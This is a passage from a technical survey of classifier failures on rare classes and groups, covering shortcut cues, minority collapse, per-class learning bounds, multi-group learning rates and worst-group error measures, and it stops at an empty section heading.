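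A model that does well on tests for a few well-known shortcuts may still rely on others. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that nobody had specified in advance. From 55,911 questions about images, they collected 11,225 that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and narrowed them down to 124 in which a misleading cue seemed to cause the mistake. In one, GPT-4o answered that a walking person was skiing, apparently because of the ski poles in the image. For each of the 124 questions, they generated ten new images containing the same cue.

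All fifteen models tested had error rates 30 to 50 percentage points higher on images with a misleading cue than on ordinary images. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 50.0% on the misleading images and 14.5% on ordinary ones, where guessing would give 59%. The researchers chose the questions because models had failed on them, so the test shows that such failures exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

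The 124 questions are 0.2% of the original benchmarks, so these failures hardly affect the average error. Removing the shortcuts could even increase that error. Yang and colleagues trained one model on examples with misleading cues, and its accuracy on cues it had not seen rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had been helping it on ordinary images.

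### Minority collapse

When several classes are rare, a deep network can lose the ability to tell them apart. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this effect from theory in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* and named it minority collapse.

The last layer of a network has one list of weights, or vector, for each class. The network scores each class by multiplying its vector with the features the earlier layers compute from the input, then predicts the class with the highest score. After long training on balanced data, the angles between the class vectors become equal and as large as possible.

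To study unbalanced data, Fang and colleagues replaced a network's earlier layers with features that could take any value, and limited the total size of the features and the class vectors. This limit stands in for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Common classes count most in the mean loss, so the best use of the limited size is to separate those classes from each other. As the imbalance grows, the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrink. Beyond a certain ratio of common to rare examples, these vectors become identical, so the network gives all the rare classes the same score for any input.

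Fang and colleagues proved that the vectors converge as the ratio goes to infinity, and found numerically that they merge at a finite ratio. Hong and Ling worked out the exact ratio at which this happens in 2024, according to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026). *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves a similar result for contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together. The proof covers the case of one common class and several equally rare ones.

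Fang and colleagues found the same collapse in real networks. They trained two types of network on two sets of small images, each with ten classes, after removing most of the images from some classes. Complete collapse could require extreme imbalance. In one type of network, with seven common classes and three rare ones, it occurred at ratios of 3,000 and 5,000 to one. For comparison, they mention a language data set with a ratio above 100 and a set of scene photographs with a ratio of about eight. But the angles between the vectors shrink well before the vectors merge, so a network can confuse rare classes at lower ratios too.

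In another experiment, Fang and colleagues gave each rare class six training images and each common class 6,000. The error on the rare classes ranged from 66% to 94%, depending on the network and the number of rare classes. A high error is unsurprising with so few images, but it was lower when the common classes also had only six images each, so adding data to the common classes alone had raised the error on the rare ones.

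The highest of these errors, 94%, came from a network trained on seven common classes and three rare ones. Its error on the common classes was about 8%. If the test set had the same class proportions as the training set, the average error would also have been about 8%, because the rare classes together make up only 0.04% of the training examples.

Repeating the rare images during training moved the class vectors apart again. With one network this cut the error on the rare classes from 80% to 43%, but in the case with 94% error it cut the error by less than three points. Repeating each image 1,000 times, enough to balance the classes completely, never gave the best result. Collapse is therefore only part of the problem, since copies of six images add no new information about what the class looks like.

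### Compression, privacy noise and data augmentation

Any step that limits how closely a model fits its training data can raise error most on a rare group. In 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, adding a strong penalty on large weights to ordinary training raised average error on Waterbirds from 2.7% to 4.3%, but raised worst-group error from 40% to 79%. On CelebA, average error fell by one percentage point while worst-group error rose by three.

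Compression, which shrinks a network by deleting some weights or storing them less precisely, could do similar harm. Developers who check only average accuracy may not notice that a rare class has suffered. Differentially private training can also hurt rare classes. It limits the influence of each example and adds random noise to every update, so that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular person's data were in the training set. In a batch of 1,000 examples, a class with a 1% share supplies only 10 of these limited contributions, but the noise is the same for all classes, so it can drown out what the batch contains about the rare one. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, can hurt even a common class. For example, changing the colours doesn't make a bicycle harder to identify, but it may make a lemon look like a lime. Comparing each class's error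 before and after each of these steps would show whether the step had harmed any class.

### Telling the causes apart

Comparing the failing class's error on training data with its error on new data is a useful first check of the cause. A simple model already fails on the training data when classes overlap, while a flexible model that has few examples or uses a shortcut may fit the training data perfectly and fail only on new examples.

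The check has exceptions. A flexible model can memorise overlapping examples, so zero training error doesn't rule out overlap. A shortcut can cause errors on the training data if training is short or the penalty on weights is strong. After one pass through Waterbirds, the network of Sagawa and colleagues had a worst-group error of 93% on both training and test data. Minority collapse also causes errors on the training data, because a network cannot label examples correctly if it gives several classes the same score. These errors are easy to overlook because the rare classes contribute so little to the total.

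Several causes can also be present at once, so a second check is usually necessary. *Change is Hard* classifies the Waterbirds dataset as having a misleading correlation, unequal attributes and unequal classes.

| Cause | Error on the failing class in training data | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with unequal shares | High, unless the model has memorised the examples | Moving the threshold lowers the error but adds many mistakes on the common class |
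| Overlap with equal shares | High, unless the model has memorised the examples | Most mistakes go to neighbouring classes, and more data of the same kind doesn't help |
| Few examples in a flexible model | Often zero | More examples of the class lower the error on new data |
| Shortcut feature | Often zero, but high after short training or with a strong penalty on weights | Changing only the shortcut, such as the background, changes the answer |
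| Minority collapse | High | The last-layer vectors of the rare classes are nearly identical |

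## What learning bounds guarantee about a single class

A flexible model can label every training example correctly and still fail on new members of a class, so a low training error doesn't show that the model will classify new members correctly. Learning theory offers bounds, which guarantee with a stated probability that a classifier's true error exceeds its training error by no more than some margin. The standard bound limits only the average error. The same argument gives a bound for a single class, but the margin depends on the number of training examples from that class, however large the rest of the training set is.

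### The standard bound

Suppose first that someone fixes a classifier before looking at the data, then draws n examples independently from the population. Each example scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The mean of the scores is the observed error, and its expected value is the true average error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about means of independent bounded quantities, the chance that the true average error exceeds the observed error by more than ε is at most

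e^(−2nε²)

Training complicates this, because it picks the classifier after seeing the data, and a classifier that looks good may only have been lucky. If training chooses from M classifiers, the chance that at least one of them has a gap larger than ε is at most the sum of the M separate chances, or M × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the probability of failure that the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives

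**true average error ≤ training error + √(ln(M/δ) / (2n))**

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all M classifiers at once, including the one training picks. The margin is of order 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the set of classifiers is infinite, a measure of its richness replaces ln M. A common one is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way.

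The guarantee covers only the average error because a score records whether an answer was wrong, but not which class the example belonged to. Classes appear among the examples in proportion to their shares of the population. If one classifier makes 100 mistakes on a single class and another spreads 100 mistakes evenly across classes, both have the same mean score and get the same guarantee. The second step counts classifiers and adds no information about classes.

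A developer could still try to get a guarantee for one class by dividing the bound by the class's share, as in the first section. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin for one fixed classifier is 0.39 percentage points. For a class with a 0.1% share, dividing by the share gives a margin of 387 points, which guarantees nothing because no error can exceed 100%. The developer would need about 150 million examples to bring that class's margin down to 10 points this way.

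### One class as a sample of its own

The division wastes information, because it allows for the possibility that all the bad luck in the sample fell on the rare class. A better method uses only the examples of that class. Once we know which n_k of the n examples belong to class k, those examples are independent draws from class k, and their mean score has the true class error as its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with n_k in place of n. For a guarantee on all K classes at once, we also add up the chances of failure over the classes, which gives

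**true error on class k ≤ training error on class k + √(ln(KM/δ) / (2n_k))**

The total number of examples no longer appears. The table gives the margin in percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Examples | One fixed classifier, one class | A million classifiers, one class | A million classifiers, ten classes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
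| 1,000 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 91.7 | 97.8 |

In the example above, 100,000 examples contain about 100 of the rare class. For one fixed classifier, the margin is therefore 0.39 points for the average error and 12.2 points for the rare class. The rare-class margin is still large, but it is far smaller than the 387 points obtained by dividing the average margin by the class's frequency. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 150 examples of the class, or about 150,000 examples in all if the developer collects them at random. The division method would need a thousand times as many.

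The number of classes has little effect on the margin because it appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 examples, going from one class to ten widens the margin by about two percentage points. The number of classifiers is a bigger problem, since a neural network can represent far more than a million of them.

### A bound on the worst class

Saito and colleagues, whose three-class example appears in the first section, propose a training method with a guarantee for the worst class. The developer chooses a target, such as 25%, for the training error of every class. The method is a form of boosting, which trains a series of classifiers and combines them by majority vote. After each round, the method shifts weight towards the classes whose training error is still above the target. Saito and colleagues prove that the combined classifier eventually meets the target on every class, provided that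 each classifier in the series meets it on classes that together hold somewhat more than half of the weight.

Their second theorem concerns new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-class error ≤ target + 2C/√n* + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2n*))

Here n* is the number of training examples in the class with the highest true error, and C measures the richness of the set of classifiers. Nobody knows in advance which class will have the highest true error, so a corollary replaces n* with the size of the smallest class.

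#### Does the proof need a factor for the number of classes?

As written, the proof needs a correction for the number of classes, K. It starts from a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for any one class named in advance, then applies this bound to the class that turns out to be the worst. But the worst class depends on the learned classifier, which depends on the training data, so the bound has to hold for all K classes at once. The simplest repair is to replace δ with δ/K, which changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2K/δ).

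This repair is unnecessary for a finite set of classifiers. The class on which each classifier has its highest true error does not depend on the sample, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to that class and add up the chances of failure over the M classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-class error is then at most the largest class error in training plus √(ln(M/δ) / (2n_min)), where n_min is the size of the smallest class. The number of classes is needed only for a separate guarantee on each class. This argument doesn't carry over directly to the infinite set of networks that Saito and colleagues use, because the sum requires a finite number of classifiers.

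The repair adds little relative to the size of the bound. With 100 examples in the smallest of four classes and 95% confidence, the last term is 41 points without the factor and 48 with it. If the target is 50%, the bound is at least 91% and 98% respectively, before adding the term for richness.

#### Does the imbalance ratio matter?

Saito and colleagues' bound contains only the size of the smallest class, not the imbalance ratio (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest). They therefore conclude that a highly unbalanced training set does no harm if every class has enough examples. Earlier work often uses the imbalance ratio as the measure of difficulty.

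This is right about the margin between training error and true error, but the ratio can still affect the training error itself. The bound assumes that every class has already met a target in training. Their method can meet it on unbalanced data because it weights each class's error directly, whereas ordinary training gives common classes more weight. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues in the previous section, networks did worse on classes with six training images when the other classes had 6,000 images than when the other classes also had six. The smallest class was the same size in both cases, so the ratio, or the extra data that came with it, made the difference.

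Their test on artificial data doesn't settle the question either. It has four overlapping classes, three of them always ten times as large as the fourth. They repeated it with 10, 50 and 100 examples in the smallest class and measured the worst-class error on new data.

| Examples in the smallest class | Ordinary training | Training with fixed class weights | Saito and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
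| 10 | 71.0% | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| 50 | 68.0% | 53.8% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 65.1% | 47.5% | 45.5% |

Worst-class error falls as the smallest class grows, which is consistent with the bound. But the ratio is 10 in every row, so the test can't show that the ratio is unimportant. Testing that would require keeping the smallest class at 100 examples and varying the size of the others. The total number of examples also rises from 310 to 3,100, which may account for part of the improvement. When the smallest class has 100 examples, most of the benefit comes from weighting the classes at all, since fixed weights already lower worst-class error to 47.5%. The new method's average error at that size is 34.1%, against 29.0% for ordinary training.

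The margin can be large for a flexible model, as in a second artificial test with five equally common classes and 100 training examples per class. After ordinary training, the highest class error was 13% on the training data and 52% on new data. This 39-point gap is larger than the table's 12 points for one fixed classifier and 29 points for a choice among a million. With a target of 25%, the new method had a highest class error of 24% on the training data and 28% on new data. Its average error was 23.9%, almost the same as the 23.4% from ordinary training.

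A class can have a small margin and still have a high error. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, the smallest class had 1,327 training examples, which gives a margin of only 3.4 points for one fixed classifier. Ordinary training still produced a worst-class error of 98.3%, with an average error of 12.4%. Some characters, such as the letter O and the digit zero, look nearly the same, so overlap between classes is a more likely cause than a shortage of examples. The new method reduced the worst-class error to 63.7% but raised the average to 17.5%.

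### Why more data on other groups may not help

The bounds so far are upper limits on error, and a better method might achieve lower error. A lower bound rules this out by showing that every method must sometimes do badly.

Suppose a classifier cannot tell the members of a rare group apart, so it must give them all the same answer. One of two labels is right for 55% of the group, but nobody knows which. If both are equally plausible beforehand, the best any method can do is follow the majority of the group's training examples. With 100 examples, the majority gives the wrong label about 16% of the time. The group's error is then 55% instead of 45%, the lowest any classifier could reach. This ten-point difference is called the excess error. With 1,000 examples, the chance of this mistake is below 0.1%. A million examples from other groups would not reduce it if the label in those groups is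 unrelated to the label in this one.

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto proved a more general result in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022). They consider two classes of unequal size whose distributions are smooth but otherwise unknown, and a test population in which both are equally common. In the worst case, excess error shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of minority examples, so halving the excess error takes eight times as many. Discarding majority-class examples until the classes are equal in size achieves this rate, so no method that keeps the extra data can improve on it.

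This result is about the hardest distributions. Extra data from the common group can help with the rare one if the groups overlap heavily or follow the same rule. In the bird dataset described earlier, photographs of waterbirds over water can help a network learn what a waterbird over land looks like, as long as it learns to recognise the bird and not the background.

### Matching the best classifier for every group

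The bounds above assume separate classes, but demographic groups overlap. A patient can belong to the groups "over seventy", "women" and "treated at this hospital", and a different classifier may work best for each. Multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona formalised in 2021, asks for one predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best classifier for that group. Given a list of groups and a set of benchmark classifiers, the requirement is

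error on group g ≤ lowest error of any benchmark classifier on g + ε, for every group g

*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example that the predictor may have to come from outside the benchmark set. Two groups overlap so that a third of the people belong only to the first, a third to both and a third only to the second. The probability that the label is "yes" in these three parts is 1/2, 2/3 and 0, respectively. The benchmark set contains only two classifiers, "always yes" and "always no". "Always yes" is better for the first group, with an error of 42%, and "always no" is better for the second, with an error of 33%. A predictor that answers "no" for people who are only in the second group and "yes" for everyone else has an error of 42% on the first group and 17% on the second, so it satisfies the requirement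 for both groups, which neither benchmark classifier can do.

The requirement is relative to the benchmark classifiers, so a predictor with an error of 40% on a group meets it if every benchmark classifier also has an error of 40% on that group.

#### Two ways to build the predictor

If a developer knew that only one group mattered, training on that group's n_g examples would give an error gap of order √(ln M / n_g) to the best of M benchmark classifiers. Satisfying every group at once takes more data. Tosh and Hsu (2022) report in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* that Rothblum and Yona's original method needed a number of examples that grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted gap. Halving the gap would therefore take 256 times as much data.

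Tosh and Hsu give two better methods. The simpler one starts with the classifier that has the lowest average training error. It then looks for a group on which some benchmark classifier does better by more than a set tolerance, and adds a rule to the front of a list: if the person is in this group, use that classifier. It repeats this until no such group is left. A new rule can undo an earlier correction for an overlapping group, but the process still stops, because each rule changes the answers only inside its own group and lowers the error there, so the average training error falls every time. If the average starts at 10%, every group makes up at least 1% of the training data and every rule lowers its group's error by at least five points, then each rule lowers the average by at least 0.05 points, so the list can have at most 200 rules.

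The second method achieves a gap of order √(ln(M|G|) / n_g), where |G| is the number of groups. This is the rate for a single known group, apart from a logarithm of the number of groups. The method treats each pair of a classifier and a group as an expert that makes predictions only for members of the group. It goes through the training examples one at a time and raises the weight of experts that predicted well. For each new case, the final predictor picks one of the resulting sets of weights at random and draws an expert from it, so the same patient could get different answers on different days. The method also has to keep a weight for every pair, which is impossible when the set of classifiers or groups is very large.

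If each group has a benchmark classifier that makes no errors on it, the gap falls as 1/n_g, without the square root. Tosh and Hsu claimed that a simple majority vote also achieves this rate, but withdrew the claim in a 2024 revision because their analysis was incorrect.

#### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 improve on these results. Ardeshir and colleagues extend the 1/n_g rate to infinite collections of groups with finite VC dimension, again assuming that each group has a perfect classifier. They also separate a guarantee for all groups at once from a guarantee for any one group. The second has no term for the number of groups, so it needs fewer examples. It is enough when the predictor will face only one group, unknown during training. The training step is computationally intractable in general.

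*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) weakens the assumption of a perfect classifier. The faster rate also holds for a group if the benchmark set contains the best possible classifier for that group and the likelier label's probability is always well above 50%, for example at least 90%. The same predictor achieves a rate of 1/n_g on the groups that meet this condition and 1/√n_g on the others, and the developer doesn't need to know which groups meet it.

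Sun and colleagues also compare the weighting method with splitting the population into cells of people with exactly the same group memberships and training a classifier in each. In the worst case, splitting multiplies the gap by the square root of the number of groups, or 10 for 100 groups. The weighting method multiplies it by only the square root of the logarithm of that number, about 2. They prove that no method can avoid this logarithmic factor in general, even with only two benchmark classifiers. The number of classes dropped out of the earlier argument for a finite set because the learned classifier had to belong to the set, whereas here it can combine benchmarks in different ways for different groups. Their proof uses groups that each contain half of the population, so the factor comes from the number of groups and not from their rarity.

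*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) avoids keeping a weight for every pair of a group and a classifier. The method needs only a routine that finds the best pair for a weighted set of examples. The number of examples it needs grows as (d_G + d_H)/ε², where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the classifiers, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better. The random choice can also be removed in most practical cases, so that the same patient always gets the same answer. Finding the best pair can still be intractable, even when finding the best group and the best classifier separately is easy.

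The ε in that result is a gap multiplied by the group's share, so small groups again get a weak guarantee. Dividing ε by the smallest group's share, s, gives a bound on the gap for every group, but the number of examples needed then grows as 1/s². Okoroafor reduces this to 1/s when each person belongs to a limited number of groups that a program can list, such as groups formed by combining a few attributes.

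The table compares these results for a smallest share of 1% and a permitted gap of five points. It leaves out constants and the terms for the size of the two sets, so the figures show how the methods compare but not how many examples a real project would need.

| Method | Main condition | Total examples grow as | With s = 1%, ε = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosh and Hsu, list of rules | Finite VC dimensions | 1/(s²ε³) | 80 million |
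| Okoroafor, general method | Finite VC dimensions | 1/(s²ε²) | 4 million |
| Tosh and Hsu, weighted experts | Finite sets | 1/(sε²) | 40,000 |
| Okoroafor, limited memberships | Few groups per person | 1/(sε²) | 40,000 |
| Ardeshir and colleagues | A perfect classifier for each group | 1/(sε) | 2,000 |

Every row contains the smallest share, s. A developer who samples at random has to collect about 1/s examples to get one from the smallest group.

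### Choosing which groups to sample

A developer who can decide where to collect data avoids that problem. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can request examples from any of k groups and use earlier results to choose which to sample next. The usual goal is a classifier whose worst-group error is within ε of the lowest that any classifier in a given set achieves.

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) review the known rates in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*. For a set of classifiers with VC dimension d, k groups and a permitted gap of ε, the total number of examples grows as (d + k)/ε² in general, as two papers established in 2024 for a single shared classifier. If one classifier is perfect on every group, the total grows as (d + k)/ε, as researchers showed in 2017. Training separately on each group would multiply d by k instead of adding k to it. With d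 = 1,000, 20 groups and a permitted gap of five points, the general rate gives about 400,000 examples, compared with 8 million for separate training. These figures again leave out constants and logarithms. The rates don't depend on the groups' population shares, because the learner can request as many examples of a rare group as it needs.

The saving comes from training on the groups together. When a perfect classifier exists, the 2017 method trains on an equal mixture of all the groups until the average error is below some small value. At most half of the groups can then have an error more than twice that value, since otherwise the average would be higher. The learner tests the classifier on each group, keeps it for the groups where it does well and repeats the process with the rest. The number of remaining groups at least halves each time, so 16 groups need at most five rounds. Each group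 ends up with a classifier that works for it, though the classifier may differ between groups.

According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), most methods for the general case treat learning as a game between two players. One player chooses a classifier, and the other chooses a mixture of the groups on which that classifier does badly. Repeating this moves the classifier towards a low worst-group error. The paper also counts the separate rounds of data collection, which matters to a hospital or survey team that can't collect new examples after every update.

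The usual goal is to minimize the error on the worst group, which doesn't necessarily keep the error low on the others. If noise makes an error of 40% unavoidable on one group, a classifier can have an error of 40% on every other group and still meet that goal.

Label noise also makes the task harder than these rates suggest. Hanashiro and colleagues study the case where one classifier is the best possible for every group, but some labels are wrong at random. With a single group and a fixed level of noise, the number of examples needed grows as d/ε, as it does without noise. With k groups, they prove that the learner needs at least about k/ε² additional examples, unless training on each group separately takes fewer examples overall.

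Checking the classifier on each group requires the additional examples. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the best classifier has a measured error of 25%, and one that is one percentage point worse has 26%. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 10,000 examples from each group. With d = 1,000, 20 groups and a permitted gap of one point, learning takes about 100,000 examples and checking takes about 200,000. If all the labels were correct, about 102,000 examples would be enough for both.

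### Driving the average error to zero

If the true average error is exactly zero, every class error is also zero, by the weighted sum in the first section. One could therefore object that a developer can avoid a failing class by reducing the average error to zero.

The objection also has some support from learning theory. If a classifier's true average error is more than ε, the chance that it gets all n training examples right is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−nε). Adding up over M classifiers and solving for ε as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with no training mistakes has

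true average error ≤ ln(M/δ) / n

Dividing this bound by a class's share gives ln(M/δ) / (n × share), where n × share is the expected number of examples of the class. The result is about as good as a bound derived from the class's own examples, whereas dividing the standard bound made it empty. Zero training error on the whole sample means zero training error on every class, so no information about the rare class is lost. Ardeshir and colleagues use the same kind of division to get their 1/n_g rate.

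The guarantee still depends on the number of examples of the class. For a choice among a million classifiers, at 95% confidence, the class error is at most 0.17% with 10,000 examples of the class and at most 17% with 100. With ten examples the limit is 168%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Neural networks are chosen from a much larger set. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on bird photographs made no mistakes on the 56 training images of waterbirds against land backgrounds, but misclassified 40% of new ones. With 56 examples, the limit is already above 100% for a set of 2^100 classifiers, and these networks can represent far more.

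Zero average error may also be impossible. In the blood-test example from the previous section, the lowest possible average error is 0.95%, and the classifier that reaches it misses 90% of patients. Memorising the training examples would reduce the training error to zero but could not bring the true average error below 0.95%.

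## Ways to define worst-class and worst-group error

Classifiers rarely achieve a true average error of zero, so a tester who wants to know about a failing class has to choose a measure that reveals it. Testers use several such measures, which can rank the same two classifiers differently.

Two example classifiers each sort inputs into five equally common classes. The uneven classifier has class errors of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 62%, and the even classifier has an error of 14% on every class. In the formulas below, K is the number of classes and e₁ to e_K are the class errors.

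| Measure | Formula | Uneven classifier | Even classifier | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | sum of share × class error | 14% | 14% | Failures on rare classes |
| Balanced error | (e₁ + … + e_K) / K | 14% | 14% | How unequal the class errors are |
| Macro-averaged F1 | mean over classes of 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall | 0.84 | 0.86 | Whether recall or precision is low, and on which class |
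| Geometric mean of recalls | ((1 − e₁) × … × (1 − e_K))^(1/K) | 0.81 | 0.86 | Most of the effect of one failing class among many, unless its recall is zero |
| Worst-class error | largest class error | 62% | 14% | Every class but one |
| Mean over the two worst classes | (largest + second largest) / 2 | 32% | 14% | The other three classes |
| Gap | largest − smallest | 60 points | 0 points | The overall level of error |
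| Ratio | largest / smallest | 31 | 1 | The overall level of error |
| Worst-group error | largest error over pairs of a class and an attribute | at least 62% | at least 14% | Every group but one, and attributes nobody recorded |

Average error and balanced error are the same for the two classifiers, and F1 and the geometric mean differ only slightly. The F1 values are calculated as if each class's errors were split evenly among the other four classes.

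### Means over the classes

Balanced error gives every class a weight of 1/K, however common it is. This corrects the ranking in the tornado example, where Finley's balanced error is 24% and that of the forecaster who always says "no tornado" is 50%. When the classes are equally common, balanced error equals average error, so the ranking stays the same.

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The macro average is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes. Unlike balanced error, this average includes false alarms. It also changes with the shares of the classes, because precision does. Finley's F1 on tornadoes was 0.37. If tornadoes had made up half of the cases and his error rate on each class had stayed the same, it would have been 0.70.

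The geometric mean multiplies the recalls of all K classes and takes the K-th root, so a single class with zero recall makes it zero. A low but nonzero recall has less effect the more classes there are. If a classifier has 90% recall on 999 classes and 10% on the last one, the geometric mean is 0.898, close to the 0.9 it would be if the last class also had 90% recall. If recall on that class falls to 1%, the mean is still 0.896. With a thousand classes, the measure is therefore close to a test of whether any class has zero recall. CLIP, which got every image wrong in ten ImageNet classes, would score zero however well it did on the other 990.

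### Figures for the worst classes

Worst-class error is the easiest of these measures to interpret, but it depends on a single class. Averaging over the worst few classes gives a measure that is less sensitive to one unlucky result, but it depends on how many classes the tester includes. For the uneven classifier, the mean error is 62% for the worst class, 32% for the worst two and 22% for the worst three. A tester can also apply the idea to groups defined only by their size.

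The gap and the ratio compare the worst class with the best, so a classifier that gets 70% of every class wrong has a perfect score on both. The ratio also depends on whether the tester divides errors or recalls. In the uneven classifier, the worst class has 31 times the error of the best, but the best has only 2.6 times the recall of the worst. The ratio of errors is undefined when the best group has no errors, as in Microsoft's results for lighter-skinned men in the gender classification audit.

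### Splitting a group cannot lower the worst-group error

A class's error can hide a high error on part of that class, so researchers often report the largest error over pairs of a class and an attribute, such as the four combinations of bird type and background in Waterbirds.

Pairing classes with attributes splits each class into parts, and this can only raise the worst error or leave it unchanged. Suppose that a group has error e, and that a tester splits it into two parts that make up fractions w and 1 − w of the group. If their errors are e₁ and e₂, the weighted sum from the first section gives

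e = w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂

If e₁ and e₂ were both below e, the right-hand side would be below e too, which is impossible. So at least one part has an error of e or more, and splitting the groups on a list always leaves a group at least as bad as the original worst one. The argument works for any number of parts. Likewise, at least one part has an error of e or less, so splitting can't shrink the gap between the worst group and the best.

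In the gender classification audit, IBM's classifier had an error of 12.1% with everyone in one group. Its worst-group error is 20% if the tester splits people by gender, 22% by skin type and 35% by both, though the software and the photographs are the same in each case. If every photograph were its own group, any classifier that made at least one mistake would have a worst-group error of 100%. Small groups also have large sampling errors, which tend to raise the worst measured error further.

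A worst-group error of 20% over four groups is not evidence that a classifier is better than one with 30% over forty groups. Worst-group errors are comparable only if they are computed over the same list of groups, so a published error needs to include that list. When neither list subdivides the other's groups, as with gender and skin type, either one could give the higher worst-group error.

### How the grouping matters in practice

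Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, give an example where two groupings reveal different problems. In one of their four data sets, a network classifies chest X-rays by whether fluid has collected around the lungs. They selected the training images so that the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test images, it matched only half of the time, so it was useless as a shortcut. They based the design on a real case in which a network had relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

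| Ordinary training | Images selected like the training data | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Worst error, grouped by sex | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| Worst error, grouped by pacemaker | 13.1% | 44.6% |
| Gap between the sexes | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Gap between pacemaker and no pacemaker | 5.8 points | 22.0 points |

A tester who had only images like the training data would conclude that the network had a problem with one sex. On the test images, the gap between the sexes is less than half as large as on those images, and the pacemaker gap is about four times as large. The network had relied on pacemakers all along, and it was more accurate for one sex on images like the training data only because this shortcut worked more often for that sex.

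A developer who saw the first column might try to fix the problem by training with the two sexes as groups. Alloula and colleagues tried this, and the same for the matching attribute in the other three data sets, using two methods that give some groups more weight in training. The table shows the worst error when they grouped the test results by that attribute, averaged over the two methods and four data sets.

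| Groups used in training | Worst error, grouped by sex or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 29.5% |
| Sex or its equivalent | 30.6% |
| Class and shortcut | 22.1% |
| Class, shortcut, and sex or its equivalent | 20.8% |

Repeated runs differed by about two points, so the first two figures are too close to tell apart, but the drop to 22.1% is much larger. Balancing the training data by sex could hardly have helped, because each sex already made up half of it and the shortcut was common in both. A gap between groups defined by one attribute can therefore be caused by a different attribute.

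Alloula and colleagues don't recommend changing the groups used for evaluation. A hospital that wants to know whether its software works equally well for men and women should measure the error for each, whichever groups the developer used in training. They also found that randomly splitting the training groups into smaller ones made little difference to performance. Finer groups can therefore change the reported worst-group error a great deal, even when using them in training has almost no effect on performance.

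### Closing a gap by harming the best group

Suppose a screening program misses 100 of 1,000 cancers in one group of patients and 300 of 1,000 in another. The gap in miss rates is 20 percentage points. The developer can close it by finding 200 more cancers in the second group or by missing 200 more in the first, which would harm 200 patients and help nobody.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality as a goal. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies it to fairness measures that reward a smaller gap, and also uses cancer screening as an example. It argues that many such measures achieve equality by making some or all groups worse off.

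Yang and colleagues provide evidence that choosing a classifier by its gap can do harm in practice. Training produces successive versions of a classifier, and the developer has to pick one. The researchers tested rules for picking a version without group labels, and compared each rule's pick with the best pick possible with knowledge of the test results.

| Rule for picking a version | Loss in worst-group accuracy, mean over 12 data sets | Loss on NICO++ |
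|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-class error | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Lowest balanced error | 3.4 points | 7.0 points |
| Smallest gap between classes | 5.5 points | 27.2 points |
| Lowest average error | 10.2 points | 7.1 points |

NICO++ is a collection of photographs in 60 classes. Levelling down plausibly explains the large loss there, since a version that does badly on every class can have a small gap. On average, though, the gap was a better guide than average error.

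One defence of gap measures is that a gap can show where to look for a cause without anyone having to reduce it by any means available. That seems right, though the X-ray example shows that a gap can mislead when used this way. Pluralist egalitarians, who value equality alongside other things, such as finding cancers, can reply that levelling down makes the outcome better in one respect but worse overall. This answers the philosophical objection, but it doesn't help a developer whose training method minimizes only the gap, because the formula has to include the other values too.

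*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* instead proposes minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach an acceptable level. If the program had to find at least 80% of cancers in each group, it would fail at first because of the second group. Missing more cancers in the first group could never help it pass. A minimum rate still allows some levelling down, since the developer could let the misses in the first group rise from 10% to 20% without breaking the rule. Someone also has to decide what level is acceptable.

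### What the maximum leaves out

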